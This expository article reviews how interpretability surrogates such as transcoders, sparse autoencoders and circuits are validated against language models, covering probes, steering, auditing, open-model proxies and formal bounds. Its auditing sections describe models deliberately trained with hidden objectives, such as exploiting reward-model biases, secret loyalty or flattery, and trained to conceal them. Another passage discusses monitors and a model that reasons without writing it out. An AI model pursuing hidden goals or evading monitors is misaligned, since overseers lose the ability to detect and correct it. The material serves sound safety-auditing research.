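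The Boolean lookup table could pass all four criteria. The residual stream still contains $a$ to $d$ after the first layer, so a researcher could include them in the translated state. The explanation's second step could then ignore $e$ to $h$, look up the answer from $a$ to $d$, and be right on all 16 inputs. To expose this, a researcher would have to change $e$ to $h$ without changing $a$ to $d$. Palumbo and colleagues describe their criteria as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

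### Comparing features with the network's own neurons

Another way to check a surrogate is to compare it with the network's neurons, because the network certainly computes with them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 published transcoders for language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It calls a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder row and decoder column both closely match the directions of a single neuron. These features were a minority of each dictionary, but in late layers they often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations.

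They then compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B by cosine similarity, treating each Jacobian as one long vector. The transcoder scored only about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together reached about 0.05. The neuron features were also more stable. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared with a different seed, and roughly half of those were neuron features.

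Olah's warning about superposition applies to these scores, since even a good surrogate should not match the Jacobian perfectly, but it does not easily explain why the neuron features alone did as well as the complete transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only Jacobians and did not test whether the other features predict the effects of larger changes. Those features may also help recognise concepts. A transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase for 75.6% of the two-word phrases they tested, while a single neuron was for almost none.

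Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the network's strongest neurons and a small trained correction. It copied the MLP outputs much less accurately than the transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original network's. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the network's behaviour. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more strongly to later layers tended to resemble neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

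It is hard to say what a faithful transcoder would look like for an ordinary network, because the network's neurons may be polysemantic. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a language model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. The model has the same form as a TopK transcoder, so its own neurons can serve as the correct answer when checking a transcoder trained on it.

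A transcoder given the right number of features and active features reproduced the MLP's output with a normalised error of only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest feature was 0.709. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same outputs had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. The transcoder, which models the MLP's computation, therefore recovered the neurons better than the autoencoder, which models the output representation, but neither came close to recovering them fully.

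The loss favoured the wrong mechanism in the Boolean example, but a transcoder with the network's own weights would have had zero error here. Training failed to find that better solution, so this surrogate's unfaithfulness was at least partly a failure of solution verification.

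## Valid for which use?

A surrogate's validity depends on its intended use, and different uses need different evidence. A transcoder that fails to recover a network's neurons is a poor guide to how the network works, but it may still have a feature that reliably detects insults, which would make it useful in a content filter. The table separates five uses, although this division is an interpretation.

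| Use | Evidence it needs | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Enough of the suggestions survive testing to repay the effort | A wasted test |
| Detecting a known property | Few misses and false alarms on labelled examples, including unfamiliar kinds | A missed case or a false alarm |
| Steering behaviour | The output changes as intended and stays fluent and relevant | Bad output |
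| Auditing for unknown problems | Auditors find planted problems that they were not told about | A false lead or an overlooked problem |
| Concluding that something is absent | A low, measured rate of missing problems of that kind | False reassurance |

Researchers often compare surrogates with simpler methods. Even a surrogate that is accurate enough for a use may not be worth the effort if a simpler method does better.

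### Suggesting hypotheses

Suggesting hypotheses is the least demanding use of a surrogate, because researchers test each suggestion before relying on it. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind were preparing data for a detector of harmful requests. One of the sparse-autoencoder features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They read the prompts and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks alone. For this purpose it did not matter whether the feature was faithful to the network, because the researchers could confirm the problem by reading the prompts.

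*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a feature that was active on ungrammatical text. The feature often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and the disputed sentences often did look ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. However, a simple classifier trained on the network's raw activations found the same kind of errors.

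Similarly, in a collection of human and AI-written texts, a feature for punctuation led the researchers to notice that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could also have learned this from an ordinary classifier, which was most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Surrogates can therefore suggest hypotheses, but their main advantage in these cases was convenience, because websites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and examples for published features.

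### Detecting a known property

The usual simple method for detecting a property is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and learns the weights $w$ from labelled examples. A sparse-autoencoder probe does the same with a small set $I$ of features:

$$s_{\text{linear}}(x) = w \cdot x + b \qquad\qquad s_{\text{SAE}}(x) = \sum_{i \in I} v_i\, f_i(x) + c$$

Smith and colleagues expected the sparse version to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it has only a few meaningful features available, which should leave fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

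They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 training prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply. Some of the harmless ones asked for an innocent task on harmful text, such as counting its words. They ran the final test on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training prompts.

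They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes with a single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but still did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

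Part of the explanation is that the autoencoder loses relevant information. A linear probe's weighted sum can be split into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

A probe given only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ cannot use the second part. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on reconstructions, AUROC fell by only 0.0018 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. Testing only the familiar kind would have suggested that the autoencoder preserved almost everything relevant.

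They are unsure what else went wrong. The network may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned those concepts badly. They also say the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had used autoencoder features to clean the linear probe's training data.

The harmful-intent study covers one property, while Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 data sets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They also made the tasks harder by reducing the number of examples, making one class rare, corrupting some labels or changing the kind of text between training and testing. Their main comparison simulates choosing whichever of several methods does best on validation data. They checked whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to those methods improved the result on separate test data. Selecting on validation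 data avoids the misleading result that researchers could get by trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score.

Adding the autoencoder probes did not help on average. With plenty of balanced data, they were the chosen method on 14 of the 113 data sets, but average performance fell slightly. Where corrupted labels or a change in the kind of text made the validation data unreliable, the researchers compared autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and the autoencoder probes did worse.

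The choice of baseline made a large difference. The first experiments used only the activations at the last token of each text, and autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets. When the autoencoder probes could use the highest activation of each feature anywhere in the text, they won 19.6% of the time on a sample of 60 data sets, but the baselines were still limited to the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

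Some failures of detection come from labels rather than features. In *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, features that the researchers chose by their published labels detected 500 concepts with an average AUROC of 0.695. When they instead chose the feature that best separated labelled examples, the average rose to 0.917. That is close to the 0.942 of the best method, which simply takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept:

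$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

A classifier that only counted words, without using the network, scored 0.914. It probably did better because a language model had written the test texts, but its score shows that 0.917 is little evidence of anything specific to the network.

These comparisons all concern properties that someone could name in advance and illustrate with examples. Supervised probes have a natural advantage on such properties, and the results are less informative about searching for something unexpected. Smith and colleagues still considered detecting harmful intent important enough to count failure at it against autoencoders as a practical tool. This failure, together with similar results elsewhere, led the team to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. By December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the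 team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on practical safety problems.

### Steering behaviour

Wu and colleagues also tested how well different methods make a model include a given concept in its answers. They gave two Gemma 2 models ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

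$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and the score is zero if any rating is zero. A method therefore gets no credit if it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question.

| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
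| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.157 |

Choosing features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Detection uses the encoder and steering uses the decoder, so evidence that a feature works for one is not evidence that it works for the other.

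Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active mainly in posts with that tag. They also used a score that estimates how strongly a feature affects the output, discarded the weaker candidates and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then chose a steering strength for each pair separately.

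With these features, steering for several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but still below prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed when only the presence of the concept counted, so it comes largely from how well the steered model writes and follows instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier paper, which used different concepts, and prompting also scored better on their simpler topics than on the original ones. They also selected the features that seemed most promising, whereas *AxBench* started from a list of concepts and needed a feature for each. Their results support the claim that some features steer well and that labelled data can help find them. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept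 still has to test whether a suitable feature exists.

### Auditing for unknown problems

An auditor does not know in advance which concepts to look for, so a supervised probe is not enough. Surrogates might have an advantage because they provide thousands of candidate concepts that nobody has to name first.

The best-known success is an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

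This shows that surrogates can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much they contributed. The successful teams also had the training data, which the fourth team lacked, and they could attack the model with unusual prompts. One model with one hidden objective is also a very small sample.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models in all. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

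| Agent's tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model writes varied openings for the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the audited model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model. In general, tools that use the network's internals helped somewhat with models trained on documents, but only if those models had the weaker kind of training against confessing. For those models, the average success rate was 46.9% with such tools and 40.2% without them.

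A surrogate may contain the information an agent needs even when the agent performs poorly with it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate useful output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a correct guess. The tool's design also matters. The autoencoder tool showed features from 50 general prompts, so it may have missed behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

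These results do not contradict the 2025 exercise, in which skilled people chose their own experiments, but they mean that researchers should validate a surrogate meant for auditing together with whoever will use it. More recent tools may do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents given text descriptions of activations outperformed baselines on an automated auditing benchmark.

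### Concluding that something is absent

Suppose an auditor looks through a surrogate's features, finds none that suggests deception and concludes that the network doesn't deceive. The conclusion may be wrong even if the surrogate is accurate, meaning that everything it shows is true of the network. To establish that something is absent, the auditor also needs the surrogate to be complete, meaning that everything relevant in the network appears in it. Completeness isn't needed to establish that something is present, because one accurate feature and a test to confirm it are enough.

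The concept may be missing from the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found partly different features in runs with different seeds, so any single dictionary probably omits many concepts. The concept may also be in the dictionary under a misleading label. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for Italy would have missed it.

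A correctly labelled feature can also respond to only some forms of a concept. The same researchers found a feature for the phrase "living room" that scored 0.99 on English sentences. When they translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase. An auditor who relied on it would have concluded that the French texts did not mention living rooms.

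For a known property, researchers can check for some omissions by training a probe on the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. If the probe detects the property, the surrogate has left out information about it. Researchers cannot train such a probe for a problem nobody has thought of, because they have no labelled examples of it.

They can, however, measure how often an audit misses problems that someone else has planted. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a network has a certain kind of problem, and let $r$ be the probability that the audit finds the problem if it exists. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability that the network has the problem despite a clean result is

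$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20% and $r$ is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*. A clean result lowers the probability only to about 9.5%. If $r$ were 99%, the probability would fall to about 0.25%. A method that is good enough to find problems may therefore provide little reassurance when it finds none.

Measuring $r$ well requires many different problems. If a tool found all 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* every time, the 95% upper limit on the share of behaviours it misses would still be about 19%, because $0.81^{14} \approx 0.05$. That limit also assumes the planted behaviours are a random sample of those an auditor might meet. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the agent must always make ten guesses, so the success rate doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly accuse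 a harmless model.

### An open model as a surrogate for a closed one

Companies usually keep the weights of their most capable models secret, so outside researchers often study an open model and hope that their findings also apply to a closed one. The whole open model is then the surrogate, and the closed model is the target. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) measured how far such findings carry over among 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

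Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question $x$, they calculated how strongly a model favoured one answer over the other. They then removed one sentence $i$ at a time and measured the change:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) \qquad\qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

The first quantity is the model's prediction, and the second is the attribution for that sentence. Two models can make the same prediction but have different attributions. For example, both might have $\ell = 3$, but removing the opening sentence might lower $\ell$ to 0.5 in one model and only to 2.9 in the other. The model that drops to 0.5 relies on that sentence, while the other hardly uses it.

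The researchers compared models by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear fit to the other's values explains. They could compare internal signals only between open models.

| What they compared | Models | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | All | 0.718 |
| Attributions for sentences | All | 0.451 |
| Attributions for single words | All | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each part of the text | Open | 0.904 |
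| Size of the internal change after removing a sentence | Open | 0.843 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer | Open | 0.201 |

The open models' attention fell on much the same parts of the text, but attention in one model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Agreement in attention, an internal signal, was therefore no better a guide to attributions than agreement in predictions. Nobody has made the same comparison for the closed models, because it would require their weights.

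Much of the agreement in predictions comes from the models' agreement on which questions have the answer "yes". When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "yes", the median agreement for predictions fell to 0.498, against 0.428 for attributions. For questions whose correct answer was "no", the figures were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than predictions did. Agreement on attributions is therefore not always lower than agreement on predictions, but a high score for one is weak evidence about the other.

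Averages also hide differences between prompts. In one test, Qwen 2.5 14B predicted which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the rest, it was right only 47% of the time. How strongly Qwen favoured its answer did not help identify the prompts on which its predictions were reliable.

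Chlenski and colleagues recommend validating a surrogate at the level of the analysis it will be used for. Agreement in answers can support using an open model to predict a closed model's answers. A claim about which sentence mattered requires comparing attributions, and a claim about circuits requires intervening on the internals, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

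Even for a single use, the amount of evidence needed depends on what happens if the surrogate is wrong. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) built this idea into V&V 40, its 2018 standard for computational models of medical devices. Engineers first state the question they want to answer and the model's role in answering it. They then assess the model's risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for stricter verification and validation, and for validation tests that more closely resemble the actual use.

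For example, engineers might use a simulation of a stent, a tube that holds an artery open, to choose which sizes to test in a laboratory. If the simulation is wrong, the laboratory tests may still reveal the problem. But if the simulation replaces those tests, the same error could injure patients, so the engineers need much stronger evidence that the simulation is accurate.

The same reasoning applies to surrogates, although the standard was not written for them. A feature used to flag conversations for a person to review has less influence than one used as the sole basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The second use also requires concluding that something is absent, so it needs evidence of completeness.

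Anthropic's current practice is similar. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the team had shifted from trying to fully explain networks to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In the terms of the ASME standard, Anthropic limits the tools' influence because the evidence for them is limited.

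Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor the model by reading what it writes. If monitors of internal activity have to make up for this, they will have more influence on safety decisions and will need stronger validation than they do now.

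## How far beyond the tested inputs does validity reach?

A surrogate's validation domain is the range of inputs and interventions over which researchers have compared it with the original network. Describing it requires stating at least the data, the layer, and the size and kind of the interventions. For example, a researcher might compare a transcoder with the MLP in layer 6 on a million tokens of English web text, and remove single features to check their effects one layer later. These tests give no direct evidence about Korean text, layer 11, or changes to fifty features at once.

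The size of an intervention matters because a surrogate can be exact near ordinary inputs and wrong further away. Suppose part of a network computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, the surrogate returns $x$, and every test input is close to 2. Both give 1 if a researcher lowers the input from 2 to 1, but if the input is lowered to −1, the network gives 0 and the surrogate gives −1, an error that tests with small changes would miss.

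### Averages and rare inputs

Like the loss-recovered score, any average over a corpus can hide large errors on rare inputs. It also applies only to one mix of inputs. If a share $p$ of the inputs is of some rare kind, the average error is

$$\bar{e} = (1-p)\,e_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,e_{\text{rare}}$$

Suppose a surrogate's error is 0.1 on ordinary text and 5 on requests for malware, and one in 10,000 test inputs is such a request. Its average error on the test inputs is 0.1005. If someone then uses the surrogate to monitor a service where one request in ten is for malware, the average error rises to 0.59.

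The test may also miss the rare inputs altogether. If a kind of input occurs once in a million, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A researcher would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Collecting examples deliberately takes much less work, but only someone who already suspects a problem can do that.

### The effect of the training data

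A surrogate's training data also affects which features it learns. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that autoencoders learn unreliable features from text unlike what the network learned to predict. They therefore used each network to generate training text for its autoencoders, prompting it with only the marker that begins a document. For each network and data set, they trained two TopK autoencoders with different seeds and counted the features that both learned.

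For Pythia 2.8B, the two autoencoders shared 29% of their features when trained on the network's own text, 22% when trained on either of two collections of instructions and answers, and 13% when trained on a third, FLAN. Only FLAN made a clear difference for the smaller Pythia 1.4B, where the autoencoders shared 61% of their features when trained on FLAN and 71% when trained on the other three data sets.

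In four of five other networks, Cho and colleagues found higher agreement between seeds with either of two collections of ordinary web text than with text the networks had generated. They suggest that these networks had already been trained on similar web text. With only two seeds per data set, small differences mean little. The experiment also did not match features learned from one data set with those learned from another, so it is evidence that the data affect how reproducible the features are, but only indirect evidence that the data affect which features appear.

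Cho and colleagues also tested the autoencoders on five kinds of text. Those trained on FineWeb, one of the web collections, disturbed the network's predictions significantly more than those trained on the network's own text. Those trained on the other collection, the Pile, did about as well as those trained on the network's own text. The FineWeb autoencoders' features were usually more reproducible between seeds than those of autoencoders trained on the network's own text, so high agreement between seeds doesn't guarantee accuracy on other kinds of text.

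In one study, a feature is called "fake" if it is active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Training the surrogate on text the network generated reduced the share of such features in five of seven networks. The name is questionable because the network also processes random tokens, and a "fake" feature may correctly describe how it does so.

### What a proof can add

Each test extends the validation domain by one input. Formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a set, could extend it to infinitely many inputs.

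This would be a real gain, because agreement at tested points does not guarantee agreement even close to them. A circuit is a surrogate made of a few of a network's own components, with the rest fixed at constant values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched image-recognition networks for small circuits whose outputs stayed within a tolerance of the full network's on sampled images. They then checked the same tolerance for every possible small change to those images. The circuits passed in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the data set. A circuit fails if even one changed image puts its output outside the tolerance, so these figures do not measure how common such images are.

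When Hadad and colleagues required a proof at every step of the search, all the circuits passed, and they were only slightly larger. On one data set, the average size rose from 16.5 components to 19.2, but the average search time went from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes.

They found a similar problem with interventions. Circuits that matched the network when the other components were set to zero, or to their average values, often failed to match it when those components took other values. The validation domain therefore includes the replacement values as well as the inputs.

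The name "formal verification" suggests that such proofs belong to verification in the engineering sense. But the question that a proof answers depends on what it compares:

| What someone proves | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|
| The training program computes the specified loss | Code verification |
| The surrogate and the network differ by at most 0.5 on every input in a set | Validation on that set |
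| The surrogate's output never exceeds 3 on the set | A property of the surrogate, not validation |
| The network's output never exceeds 3.5 on the set | A property of the network, not validation of the surrogate |

A proof about the surrogate alone would hold even if the surrogate completely misrepresented the network. But it can establish something about the network when combined with a proof that their outputs stay close. For example, if the surrogate's output never exceeds 3 and the two outputs never differ by more than 0.5, the network's output never exceeds 3.5.

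After a proof of agreement, validation still requires someone to decide whether 0.5 is accurate enough for the intended use and whether the set contains the inputs that matter.

### Bounding the difference between a layer and its surrogate

The first such bounds for surrogates of language models come from Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a surrogate $\delta$-equivalent to its layer on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activation vectors if, for every $x$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

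$$\|x - \text{SAE}(x)\|_\infty \le \delta \qquad \text{or, for a transcoder,} \qquad \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest error in any single coordinate, so no coordinate may be off by more than $\delta$.

To build the sets, they replaced words in Wikipedia sentences with synonyms and recorded the activation vector at a later word for each rewording. They then took the smallest box containing these vectors. The box includes every vector in which each coordinate lies between the lowest and highest values recorded for it, so it covers infinitely many vectors, including some that perhaps no sentence would produce.

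A verifier cannot try all of these vectors. Instead it encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines and calculates how large the difference could be. Suppose the layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, the transcoder computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.2)$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Over this range,

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = 0.5x + e_1, \qquad 0 \le e_1 \le 0.5$$

$$\text{ReLU}(x - 0.2) = 0.4x - 0.08 + e_2, \qquad 0 \le e_2 \le 0.48$$

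The verifier treats $e_1$ and $e_2$ as unknown errors that could take any value in their ranges. The difference is then

$$0.1x + 0.08 + e_1 - e_2$$

which must lie between −0.5 and 0.68. This proves $\delta$-equivalence for $\delta = 0.68$. The largest difference is really only 0.2, but the verifier allows for combinations of $e_1$ and $e_2$ that cannot occur. It could prove the exact value of 0.2 by splitting the range at 0 and 0.2 and treating each piece separately, at the cost of more computation.

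Searching for inputs where the two functions differ greatly gives a lower limit on $\delta$. At $x = 1$ they differ by 0.2, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.2. Ladner and Althoff report both lower and upper limits, and the true worst case lies between them. The verifier took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop for a typical sentence and layer.

A small $\delta$ also limits what any perturbation test inside the set could find. For any two vectors $x$ and $x'$ in the set,

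$$\big\|[\text{TC}(x') - \text{TC}(x)] - [\text{MLP}(x') - \text{MLP}(x)]\big\|_\infty \le 2\delta$$

The surrogate's prediction of how the layer responds to a change can therefore be wrong by at most $2\delta$ in any coordinate. But the definition places no condition on features, so two transcoders with quite different dictionaries could satisfy the same bound.

### How much the bounds guarantee

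Ladner and Althoff proved a typical bound below 1 for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder in layer 1. The gap between surrogate and network grew in later layers, and they found the same trend in surrogates for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. A loose verifier can't be the only reason, because the largest differences the search found also grew. However, $\delta$ is an absolute distance, so the gap can grow even when the relative error does not, if activations are larger in later layers or vary more between rewordings.

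They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a loss that also penalises the range of possible errors over a box:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{range}}$$

Retraining with $\tau = 0.1$ made the proven bound about 90% tighter, but it was still loose. The median bound was then about 50, while the boxes typically extended only 0.69 from their centres.

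Retraining did not always help. When Ladner and Althoff used very small boxes of the same size for every sentence, extending 0.01 in each direction, retraining loosened the median bound from 11 to 30. With boxes ten times as wide, it tightened the median bound from 320 to 95. Which surrogate is better therefore depends on how far from ordinary inputs it will be used.

People usually interpret a surrogate by its most active features, so Ladner and Althoff also calculated which of the top 20 features must stay in the top 20 throughout a box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. For example, take the top two of three features, where A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 4 to 6 and C from 1 to 4.5. A is certain to stay in the top two because only B can reach its minimum of 5. Since both A and C can reach B's minimum of 4, B is not certain to stay.

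By this test, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were certain to remain, even after the special training. The rest might also remain, but the proof cannot guarantee it. One reason is that the original autoencoder had about 74 active features on a typical input, but more than 8,000 could become active somewhere in the box.

Searching the boxes for the worst vectors gives the opposite limit. Ladner and Althoff measured overlap as the number of features on both top-20 lists divided by the number on either. Across five networks, the upper limit on average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 when the rewording replaced one word, and from 0.13 to 0.54 when a language model rephrased the sentence. Because these vectors come from the boxes, they may not correspond to real rewordings.

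Unstable features may come from instability in the network rather than a fault in the surrogate. The network changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor rewordings, and a faithful surrogate should reflect such changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore attribute the low number of guaranteed features to the network's fragility. This is plausible, but they did not separate cases where the prediction changed from those where it stayed the same.

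Their guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. They built a separate box for each layer from recorded activations, and did not prove that an input in the first layer's box stays inside the boxes of later layers. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the box would have to be about five times larger to connect the proofs.

### Solver-checkable circuits

Exact proofs are easier for a narrow task. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how a network the size of GPT-2 small chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark and, in a related task, between two kinds of closing bracket.

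Somani began by searching for existing circuits and testing them on new prompts. One bracket circuit was right on every prompt used to find it, but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. A second circuit, found with more prompts, failed on 1 of 256. The third was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 of the network's attention heads, so it hardly simplified the network. A quotation circuit with only 17 connections failed on 1 of 512.

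Somani then built a circuit that would be easier to check. The network already used simpler functions than GPT-2's, and Somani had removed its normalisation steps. Somani replaced attention heads with short programs that select earlier tokens by their identity and position, and adjusted only the weights that carry the programs' results. The final circuit has three connections and one such program. Its validation domain is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

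For a finite list, a researcher can compare answers by running every prompt. A proof adds more when the claim covers a continuous range, such as all small changes to the final activation vector. Let $m$ be the margin by which the correct quotation mark beats the other, and let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the weights that turn the final vector into the two scores. If every coordinate changes by at most $\epsilon$, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same when

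$$m > \epsilon\,\|u_1 - u_2\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. With a margin of 3 and a sum of 150, for example, the answer survives any change smaller than 0.02 per coordinate. The smallest limit on the actual list was about 0.015.

Somani lists what the work proves, what it only measures and what it does not claim:

| Status | Main items |
|---|---|
| Proved for the 1,280 prompts | The circuit gives the same answer as a reference program; irrelevant text does not change the answer; each connection is necessary for some prompts; the answer survives changes of up to 0.01 in the final vector |
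| Also proved | Adjusting the weights could not create a new route around the program |
| Measured | General language performance; the effects of removing components from the full network; rounding differences between the exact calculation and the running program |
| Not claimed | That the original attention heads carry out the program; that the unmodified network has a three-connection circuit; correct answers on other prompts; a similar result for brackets at this scale; agreement over the full vocabulary; verification of the whole language model |

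The circuit fails on a prompt that Somani kept from outside the list, so the restriction to that list matters. The original network also appears not to depend on the two heads that the programs first replaced, because it was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when both were removed before any replacement. The proof therefore describes the circuit Somani built and does not validate an explanation of the original network.

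Somani also left the circuit unchanged, trained a small network to imitate it, and tried to prove that a simple program agrees with the imitation. The proof succeeded for brackets. For quotation marks, the program matched every example in the data, but the solver found a short input on which the program disagreed with both the imitation and the circuit. Somani considers this approach weaker because the proof is about the imitation. It supports a conclusion about the circuit only if someone also checks that the imitation and the circuit agree on every input the proof covers.

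### Compact proofs

An older line of work uses explanations to prove that a network performs well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying them all, but a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

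Their explanation was that the network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. For anything the explanation left out, the proof had to assume the values that would do most damage. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the calculations it required:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
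| Use the network's structure and part of the explanation | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

These proofs concern the network's accuracy, so they hold whether or not the explanation is right. A short proof with a good guarantee indirectly supports the explanation that led to it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. A poor guarantee is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the worst-case assumptions may be too pessimistic.

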